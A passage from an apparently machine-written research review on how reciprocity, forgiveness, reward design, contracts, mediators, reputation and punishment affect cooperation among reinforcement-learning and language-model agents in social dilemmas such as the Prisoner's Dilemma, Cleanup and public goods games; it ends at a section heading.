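When two players each copy the other's last move, one mistaken defection makes them take turns exploiting each other, and they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This continues until another mistake, which returns them to mutual cooperation if a player cooperates when due to defect, or locks them into mutual defection until the next mistake if a player defects when due to cooperate. Over a long game with occasional mistakes, they spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection, so they average 2.25 points, the same as two players who choose at random.

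Now suppose both players use generous tit-for-tat and forgive each defection with a probability of 25%. Forgiveness restores mutual cooperation, so a mistake leads to three retaliations on average. The pair loses 1 point in the round of the mistake and 1 in each round of retaliation, or 4 points in total on average.

Players that forgive too often invite exploitation. A player that deliberately defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points at first, but loses 3 later if its partner retaliates. If the partner forgives a quarter of defections, the average loss is 2.25 points, which exceeds the gain. If the partner forgives half of them, the average loss is only 1.5 points, so the player comes out ahead. With these payoffs, and ignoring any discount on later rounds, defecting gains points on average when the partner forgives more than a third of defections.

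### How learners lose forgiveness and regain it

Learning agents have to find the right level of forgiveness by themselves. Wolfe and Plotkin gave each learner two probabilities to adjust. Reciprocity, p, is the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0.

In their game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. If a player cooperates in a share x of the rounds, its partner cooperates in a share q + (p − q)x, where p and q describe the partner's strategy. Increasing x by a small amount therefore costs c times that amount and brings back b(p − q) times it. Cooperating more often pays only if:

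p − q > c/b

The threshold was 1/2 in the main simulations. All learners started with random strategies and repeatedly changed them in the direction that most increased their average payoff against the whole population. At first, few partners were reciprocal enough for cooperation to increase a learner's payoff, so forgiveness fell almost to zero in every population, whether the learning rates were equal or varied.

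The outcome then depended on how much reciprocity was left. Fast learners lost much of theirs while they were becoming less forgiving. Slow learners that began with high reciprocity changed most of their behaviour later, when nearly everyone was defecting. By then their partners rarely cooperated, so reciprocity had little effect on their payoffs and they had little reason to lower it. The slow learners made it worthwhile for others to reciprocate. Once reciprocity had spread, forgiving became worthwhile too, and the population moved towards q = 1/2.

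With equal learning rates, too little reciprocity survived, and the population ended in unconditional defection. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this explanation by changing the rates just after forgiveness had collapsed. The population that had varied rates until then still recovered when they gave all its members the same low rate. The other population did not recover when they gave its members varied rates, because the change came too late.

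At the low point, agents in both populations answered almost every defection with defection, although one population was heading for lasting cooperation and the other for none. To see the difference, a researcher would have had to measure how often agents returned cooperation, not only how often they retaliated.

Small random changes to the learners' updates also led populations with equal learning rates to cooperate, although two learners on their own still ended in defection even with these changes. Populations of ten had mixed results even when their learning rates varied. The learners also had exact information about which change would most improve their payoff, whereas most learning agents have to estimate this from experience.

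### Rewarding agents for returning influence

A designer can build reciprocity into the reward. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, introduced the Reciprocator, an agent with an intrinsic reward for returning both help and harm. Its reward depends on three calculations:

1. It estimates the partner's influence, meaning how much the partner's action changed the Reciprocator's expected return compared with what the partner usually does. It estimates its own influence on the partner in the same way.
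2. It keeps a running balance, adding the partner's influence and subtracting its own.
3. It receives an intrinsic reward equal to the previous balance multiplied by its latest influence on the partner.

Suppose the partner cooperates half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a Reciprocator that cooperates expects 1.5 points from the round. If the partner defects, the Reciprocator gets 0, so the partner's influence is −1.5 and the balance falls from zero to −1.5 (ignoring later rounds and the Reciprocator's own influence). If the Reciprocator then lowers the partner's return by 2, it receives an intrinsic reward of −1.5 × −2 = 3, and the balance rises to −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, assuming the partner has no further influence. The balance limits how long the Reciprocator retaliates, because once the balance is positive, the Reciprocator has a reason to help.

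In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual cooperation worth −1 and mutual defection −2, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. A Reciprocator paired with an ordinary learner averaged −1.03, and its partner −1.06. These results came from calculating the agents' long-run payoffs exactly.

When agents had to learn from sampled games, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. The Reciprocator first taught its partner to cooperate. But once the partner always cooperated, its cooperation no longer differed from its usual behaviour, so its measured influence dropped to zero. The intrinsic reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. The partner defected more in response, which restored the intrinsic reward and brought the Reciprocator back to cooperating, so retaliation repeatedly restored cooperation without making it stable.

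The results were better in Coins, where agents do best together if each collects only coins of its own colour. Two Reciprocators learned to do this and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for an earlier method that models how the other agent learns. A Reciprocator also led an ordinary learner to leave more coins of the Reciprocator's colour alone. However, Reciprocators need access to every agent's rewards, and the researchers chose the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward by hand.

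### Extortion that ends in cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without an intrinsic reward by changing which partners they met in training. The explanation involves extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner responds to its partner so that the partner does best by cooperating, while the extortioner takes most of the benefit.

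With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, an extortioner might cooperate with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always cooperates with the extortioner averages 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If the partner always defects, both soon earn only 1 point a round. The partner therefore has a reason to accept the unfair arrangement.

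Weis and colleagues used agents that take the whole history of a game as input, so they can adapt to a partner during the game. The researchers trained them in three stages to show how extortion can lead to cooperation:

1. They trained an agent against partners with random fixed strategies. It learned to work out a partner's strategy during the game and play the best reply.
2. They stopped that agent's training and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first one, which adapted by cooperating on unfair terms.
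3. They paired two extortioners and kept training them. Each made cooperation the better reply for the other, and both became more cooperative.

Two fixed extortioners with the probabilities in the table would end up defecting forever, since neither would cooperate after both had defected. The trained agents avoided permanent defection because they could adapt to each other.

In the main experiment, all of this happened in a single training process. Agents played half of their 100-round games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of partner they had. In ten runs with each of two learning methods, they learned to cooperate. They learned to defect when they trained only with other learners, or when the researchers told them who their partner was.

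This is strong evidence that varied, unidentified partners helped produce cooperation. It does not show whether cooperation would last if the fixed strategies were later removed, because the agents that trained without them had never learned to adapt. The experiment also tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents have one way to retaliate.

### Retaliating for a limited time

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, gave an agent two policies, one cooperative and one that harms its partner, and a rule for switching between them. The agent does not see its partner's rewards. Instead, it predicts how the partner will respond to an action and uses its own value estimates to judge how it would fare in the partner's place:

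Cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + α Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

The second term swaps the players' roles, and α sets its weight. The harmful policy subtracts this term instead of adding it. The game's rewards stay the same, but the cooperative policy has much the same effect as a prosocial reward.

The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each step, it compares the value of the partner's move with what it would expect from a cooperative partner and adds any shortfall to a running total. Better-than-expected moves reduce the total, but never below zero. When the total passes a limit, the agent uses the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and returns to cooperation. For example, if each defection caused a shortfall of 3 and the limit was 5, the agent would overlook the first defection and retaliate after the second.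 The limit and the fixed duration provide the forgiveness that plain tit-for-tat lacks.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with an ordinary PPO learner in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A version of the agent that always used its cooperative policy was exploited, averaging 0.7 points to its partner's 3.7. When the agent switched between policies, the pair earned a combined 5.99 of a possible 6 points, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. Switching worked even when both agents were still learning.

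The method did less well in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-agent version of Cleanup in which a zap removes the other agent for five steps. The averages over five runs were:

| Pair | Zaps attempted by the new agent in training | Waste cleaned by the PPO agent | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO agents | – | 160 | 14 ± 5 |
| Always cooperative, with PPO | 31,000 ± 18,000 | 160 | 18 ± 5 |
| Switching, with PPO | 60,000 ± 29,000 | 189 | 16 ± 2 |

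The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the one that always cooperated, and its partner cleaned somewhat more. But the collective return was slightly lower. One likely reason is that an agent cannot clean while it is out of the game. The results varied so much between runs that neither the increase in zapping nor the fall in return is certain.

### What separates the two outcomes

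Retaliation can support cooperation if an agent can avoid it by cooperating. A tit-for-tat player gives its partner this choice. An agent that attacks to get more apples has reason to attack even a cooperative rival, because the rival still competes for them. Whether an attack benefits the attacker depends on the environment as well as the agents. When apples are scarce, agents are more likely to fight if a tagging beam removes the rival than if it only fines the rival and gives the attacker nothing.

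Retaliation also has to stop when the target cooperates again. Generous tit-for-tat does this by forgiving at random, the Reciprocator by settling its balance, and the switching agent by retaliating for a fixed time. Without such a limit, one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation, but if an agent forgives too easily, others gain by defecting occasionally.

The target must also be able to learn from retaliation, and enough agents must still reciprocate cooperation for the target to benefit from learning to cooperate. If agents retaliate against the punishers instead, as in the experiments with people, cooperators may stop enforcing the rules. In Cleanup, a threat may also stop an agent from free riding without the agent learning which job to do.

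A direct test of whether retaliation replaces cooperation would compare the same game with and without an intervention, record which harmful acts were responses to earlier ones, and track cooperation over time. Nikiforakis ran such a test with people and found that counter-punishment undermined cooperation. None of the studies of learning agents discussed here did all three. Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues recorded conflict without identifying what provoked it. Dasgupta and Musolesi observed early punishment of cooperators and later cycles, but their agents still cooperated much more when they were rewarded for punishing defectors.

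The CleanUp-Lite experiment comes closest to testing whether an intervention can increase retaliation without producing stable cooperation, because it compares two versions of an agent that differ in whether they can retaliate. However, it counts all zaps together, whatever prompted them, and includes only two agents. The claim is therefore plausible for learning agents, but the evidence is a single indirect and uncertain measurement.

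## Do the findings hold for agents built on language models?

Independent learners in Cleanup or the Prisoner's Dilemma start with no information about cooperation. An agent built on a language model uses a neural network already trained to predict a vast amount of human writing, including discussions of trust, fairness and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent takes a description of the game as input and replies with a move.

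Researchers study agents built on language models in two ways. They can train a model in the game, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) according to the rewards it earns. Or they can prompt an already trained model, whose weights stay fixed, so it can adapt only to what its prompt contains, such as a record of earlier rounds. Only training in the game tests whether a remedy changes what agents learn, because prompting shows how models behave after training for other purposes.

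*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained models in the game itself. *Avalon-M1* falls in between because its model learned from collective rewards in work tasks and only then played social dilemmas. The other studies discussed here, on contracts, reputations, communication and punishment, only prompted already trained models.

### Changing one learner's payoffs

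Garcia Segura and colleagues had two copies of a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in games of 20 rounds. The models answered with a single letter each round, and the PPO algorithm updated their weights. When both learned independently, they ended up defecting against each other, as most smaller learners do, and earned 1 point a round.

The researchers then turned one of the two into a "shaper", an agent trained to influence how its partner learns. The partner updated its weights after every game, while the shaper updated only after five games, using its total reward from all five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn that a move that loses points now can change how its partner plays and earn the shaper more points later.

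With ordinary payoffs, the shaper used this ability to exploit its partner. It averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, less than the partner would have earned from mutual defection. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past moves did not have this effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome, and changed nothing else. All the runs then ended in mutual cooperation, and the partner averaged 2.86 points a round.

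The form of the bonus mattered. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. A game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 shows why. Suppose the bonus raises the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6:

| Outcome | Shaper's payoff in the game | With the bonus | With the sum of both payoffs |
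|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Like Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent, a shaper rewarded with the sum does best by always cooperating, so its partner can exploit it. With the bonus, the shaper has an incentive to reach mutual cooperation, but it still earns more by defecting against a defector (1 rather than 0), so it has no reason to tolerate exploitation.

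Two ordinary learners in this version of the game still ended in mutual defection, so the bonus was not enough without shaping. In the Stag Hunt, shaping alone was enough. Two ordinary learners both hunted hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points, while pairs with a shaper consistently hunted stag and averaged 3.96 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested owner would prefer the shaper without the bonus, because exploiting its partner earns more of the game's own reward. The researchers tested only one small model and did not remove the bonus after training.

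### Training on a collective reward

The 120-billion-parameter model in *Avalon-M1* learned to work in teams of up to nine agents, with one acting as chief executive and hiring the others. All of them share the same weights, and training credits each agent with the team's total reward. No agent can therefore gain at its team's expense, so the training contained no social dilemma within a team. The agents did become more helpful to one another. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate in its reasoning rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

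The researchers tested the model in several games at intervals between training steps 50 and 200. In a fishing game, agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every stage of training, and the stock never collapsed. This is less impressive than sustained restraint in Harvest, because the agents were given the quota, while learners in Harvest have to discover the limit themselves.

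Cooperation was weaker when agents had to trust one another. In a Stag Hunt for eight agents, at least six had to hunt the stag for any of them to succeed. The share of agents hunting the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not mention self-interest more often.

In the public goods game without punishment, contributions fell to a low of 31% of the endowment, then recovered to about half, roughly their level at step 50. Agents also became more likely to stop contributing at the end. Nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of runs at step 100, and in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards.

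Another game divided the eight agents into two teams. Agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a common pool that benefited everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12% late in training. But the common pool never received more than 1%. Agents mostly kept the tokens they no longer spent against the other team, or gave them to their own team.

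The last game put a crew of eight in a chamber with too little air. Two had to leave, and die, for the other six to survive. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. Unnecessary deaths also fell, from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200.

Crews could draw lots to choose who left, but agents could refuse the result. The share of chosen agents that complied rose from 61% to 77% at step 170, then fell to 68% at step 200. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the chosen agents refused, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven agents still aboard. One chosen agent had offered to go "if the group thinks I should". Two failures are too few to establish a trend, but they show how a lottery that everyone accepts in principle can fail when each agent waits for the others to act.

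*Avalon-M1* concludes that cooperation lasted when it was enforced or was advantageous within the game, and declined when it relied on trust. The experiment cannot show that collective rewards caused the decline, because it included no comparable model trained on individual rewards. But it does show that a model can become more helpful inside its own team without becoming more cooperative in general.

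### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Environment redesign has been tested more broadly, although only with models that had already been trained. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of mechanisms in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told six models to maximise their own points and matched them in every combination.

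Without any mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others exploited it.

The mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition:** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also saw the history of that partner's earlier partners.
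- **Mediation:** Players could let a mediator choose their move, knowing in advance how it would act.
- **Contracts:** Players could agree on payments that depended on their moves.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a mediator cooperates when both players delegate to it and defects when only one does, delegating is never worse than defecting and sometimes better. When the partner delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. When the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on the player's behalf, so delegating and defecting earn the same payoff.

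A contract can go further and make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If a defector must give its partner 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection.

In a repeated game, an agent needs to be more optimistic about its partner to cooperate. With these payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.8, grim trigger is better than always defecting only if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner is above 25%.

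Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Each model's score is its average against the whole mixture of models:

| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash without | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
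| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Contracts had the best average score but divided the gains unequally. Both versions of Gemini scored above 1, meaning they earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, which is possible because payments move points between players. Claude was sometimes too generous. Mediation worked well for the four strongest models, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating would have earned them more.

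Each agent designed a contract or mediator, and the group voted on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough, since the other agents could recognise and accept it. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts could make cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. In the trust game, the rate was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%.

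Reputation did worst, as it did in some of the experiments with Q-learners. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. An agent therefore had little reason to build a good record. The average score fell when agents were told about their partner's earlier partners, although this information should have helped them distinguish justified defection from exploitation. People seem to behave differently. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity, although the experiment used a different game and tested whether people who received help passed it on.

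The researchers also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. This lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, but raised it to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts. Models that earned less became rarer, but none of the models learned, so the simulation shows that competition between fixed models can favour cooperation under suitable rules. The setup did not allow the same test for reputation.

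### One word of communication

A much simpler change is to let agents talk before they play. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in a Stag Hunt with four different models. Without communication, the models never hunted the stag. When each could send one word first, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

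A one-word promise is believable in a Stag Hunt because an agent that expects the others to hunt has no reason to break it. In a public goods game, an agent can gain by promising to contribute and then keeping its tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this too, with ten rounds and the option to punish:

| Multiplier on contributions | Communication | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
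| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, agents that could talk contributed more but earned less on average. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents which signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves points between players, and higher contributions increase the group's total, so the fall in average earnings must have come from punishment. At a multiplier of 4, four players who share the pot equally each get back every token they contribute in full. A player therefore loses nothing by contributing, and the result at that multiplier is not evidence about social dilemmas.

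The study compared communication with a curriculum, in which agents first played simpler games. After each stage, another language model wrote a lesson based on the records, and the researchers added it to the agents' prompts. Adding lessons to prompts is a weak substitute for training because it doesn't change the model's weights. Agents that completed the full curriculum earned 153.6 points in the final public goods game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents with no curriculum.

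The lessons caused the damage. Many of the early games were short Prisoner's Dilemmas, where defecting is the best choice, and the lessons encouraged agents to expect betrayal in the longer game too. When the researchers kept the games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents earned 251.1 points, more than those with no curriculum. The experiment is evidence against those lessons, not against teaching agents through a series of games.

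### Punishing the wrong players

Smaller learners learned to punish defectors when designers rewarded them for it. Finished language models have not been trained this way, and they can choose strange targets to punish. Teo (2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues ran with students. Each player received 20 tokens per round and had the same option to punish others anonymously.

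| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo cites, the option to punish raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among language models, it lowered last-round contributions slightly at every model size. Models at three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, while the largest model punished low contributors more. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of a "punishment" made no consistent difference.

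Unlike the students, the models showed almost no sign of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the three model sizes that targeted high contributors did so from the first round, before any agent had been punished. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, punished low contributors more in the first round.

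A simpler possible explanation for the lack of retaliation is that the agents may not have known they had been punished. The prompt for the punishment decision, which Teo prints in full, lists only what each player contributed in the current round and contains no record of earlier punishment. Teo also warns that the choice of targets changed considerably with the wording, and that the program counted replies it could not read as decisions not to punish. The result is weak evidence that finished models would not retaliate if they knew about past punishment, though it is good evidence that an option to punish can fail to help them.

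### Joining an institution with sanctions

In Teo's experiment, agents could not choose whether punishment was available. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let seven agents choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Both groups played a public goods game, but only one allowed members to reward or punish each other. A reward took 1 token from the giver and added 1 to the receiver, while a punishment took 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target.

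The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 or fewer of 20 tokens.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
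| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |

Llama contributed as much as people did and was just as willing to join the group with sanctions, but it almost never punished. Rewards have an advantage here because each one only transfers a token, whereas each punishment destroys four. It is less clear whether rewards would work against a determined free rider, because the successful groups contained copies of a single model and none of their members free-rode.

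The reasoning models contributed less than most of the ordinary ones, but only some of them were free riders. The two o1 models free-rode in more than half of their decisions, while o3-mini at medium effort never did and always joined the group with sanctions. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. The models also differed in many ways besides whether they reasoned. In *CoopEval*, newer models without reasoning defected just as consistently as those with it.

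The instructions may explain part of this disagreement. Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal. An ordinary model without a stated goal may default to being helpful, which in a public goods game means contributing.

### Would models write punishment into their own rules?

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) let groups of six agents propose new rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred measures such as a minimum contribution. The agents were not against penalties as such, since one proposal included a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but it did not ask members to bear the cost of enforcement.

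For comparison, the researchers used an automatic search to test many sets of rules in advance, then imposed the best one. In the public goods game, the imposed rules were to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who gave less. The researchers scored each run by combining productivity, survival and harm. The imposed rules scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules and about 0.33 for no rules.

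The ranking reversed when the researchers changed the game but kept the imposed rules. They lowered the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, so the group lost a quarter of every token contributed. The imposed rules still made agents contribute and scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the agents' own rules and 0.51 for no rules. Because the prompts in these experiments told agents what to do, the results show how well rules fit a game, not whether agents would learn to follow them.

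### Do the models respond to incentives at all?

Agents that keep cooperating after it has become wasteful may be doing so out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested for this by changing how much cooperation was worth. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. If each player contributes a fair share of 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does better on average by reaching the target only when p is above one half.

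The researchers ran 3,950 games with five recent models. Four of the models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, including levels at which the group would have done better by contributing nothing. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could not benefit anyone. Several could correctly identify which strategy had the higher expected payoff at a given level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

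Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own cash payoff mattered. That fits the suggestion that instructions explain some of the difference between *CoopEval* and the experiment with sanctioning institutions. Even with this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk.

The models did not adapt well to their partners either. When five scripted partners never contributed, the group could not reach the target, and when they always contributed the maximum, the group reached it without the model's help. Contributing nothing was the best response in both cases, but no model did so. This weakens the evidence from any experiment in which copies of one model cooperate with each other, including the fishing game in *Avalon-M1*, because a fixed habit of taking or giving a fair share would produce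 the same result.

A habit of contributing a fair share can still spread if the population is large enough. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied models with higher payoffs. Members of the same group all face the same risk of catastrophe, so whoever contributes least earns most. In a population of six, copying therefore favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, groups with too many low contributors missed the target and risked losing their savings. At moderate and high risk, copying in this larger population favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share.

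## Which works better when the two are tested side by side?

Most studies test one remedy at a time, and they use different games, learners and group sizes, so comparing their results does not show which remedy works better. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment that varied both the agents' rewards and how they were grouped, in the same two worlds.

### Evolved rewards and sorted partners

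In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 50 agents on Cleanup and Harvest. Five agents played at a time for 1,000 steps, with the standard fining beam.

The agents used reinforcement learning during games. Over many games, an evolutionary algorithm also copied agents with high returns and made small random changes to the copies' settings.

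The researchers changed the rewards by adding a small neural network, called a reward network, which turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Evolution set the network's 14 parameters, so the researchers did not have to choose in advance between something like guilt and something like envy. In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which spread if that agent had a high return. In the other, all five players in a game shared one network, which spread if the group had a high total return.

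The researchers changed the environment through assortative matchmaking, which meant ranking agents by recent cooperativeness and grouping those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. In Harvest, agents ranked as more cooperative the further their return fell below the average.

| | No reward network | Individual reward networks | Shared reward network |
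|---|---|---|---|
| **Random matching** | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest | High in both |
| **Assortative matchmaking** | Same as with random matching | High in both | Not tested |

Agents in Harvest earn a collective return of 400 when they pick apples as fast as they can. The two successful combinations did about as well as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, which used hand-designed rewards.

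### Why matchmaking needed the rewards

A simplified version of Cleanup shows why individual reward networks failed with random matching. Suppose an agent gives up 3 apples to clean, and its work grows 10 apples, which the five players share equally. The cleaner gets 2 of them, so it ends up with 1 apple fewer than if it had not cleaned, while each of the other four gains 2. With random matching, cleaners and free riders have equally helpful partners on average, so free riders get higher returns. Evolution therefore copies the free riders' reward networks, and any network that rewards its agent for cleaning dies out.

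Assortative matchmaking reverses this. In a group of five cleaners, each gets 10 − 3 = 7 apples, while a group of five free riders gets none. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If each of an agent's four partners is of its own kind with probability r and is otherwise a random member of the population, a cleaner has on average 4r more cleaners among its partners than a free rider does. Each extra cleaner brings it 2 more apples, so cleaners do better than free riders when 8r > 1, or r > 1/8.

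Matchmaking achieved nothing without a reward network, probably because the benefit of cleaning arrived too late for the agents to learn from it. An agent that cleans gets better partners only in its next game, up to 1,000 steps later. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of an immediate one, even if the agent could connect that reward to cleaning it did in an earlier game. Selfish learners in Cleanup also hardly clean at all, so matchmaking had little to sort them by.

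A reward network made cleaning immediately rewarding, so agents that had one learned to clean. Matchmaking grouped these agents together, and their high returns caused the network to spread. Matchmaking therefore worked mainly by changing which rewards evolved.

The shared network needed no matchmaking because all players in a game used the same network, so none could have a more selfish reward than the others. In the simplified example, a network that makes all five players clean produces 35 apples in total, compared with 0 for one that makes none of them clean. A network that encouraged cooperation could therefore spread even with random partners.

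Taken at face value, the experiment favours changing the rewards, since a shared reward network worked without matchmaking and matchmaking did not work without a reward network. But a shared network requires someone to give every player the same goal and select goals by the group's total. The matchmaking rule was also a weak example of environment redesign for a selfish learner. In the partner-selection experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, an agent's cooperative move could affect its games in the next round, and selfish agents learned to cooperate without any social reward.

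### What evolved, and at what cost

The evolved rewards differed between the two worlds. In Cleanup, one of the network's two final weights was close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, and the researchers suggest that agents there also needed a way to keep others from overpicking. This fits the earlier finding that guilt helped in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

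In Harvest, agents with individual networks also fined one another more often than agents with the standard shared network, and the extra fines lowered their returns. Rewards in Harvest were very equal with the standard shared network, while equality in Cleanup was lower and less stable even when the collective return was high.

The researchers tried a second version of the network that used the rewards other agents expected to receive soon, instead of those they had just received. With a shared network, this version did better than having no network, but it was less stable than the first, had lower returns and produced more fines and less equality in Harvest. It probably did worse than the first because agents must learn to predict their rewards before such a network becomes useful.

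### What the agents and the matchmaker had to know

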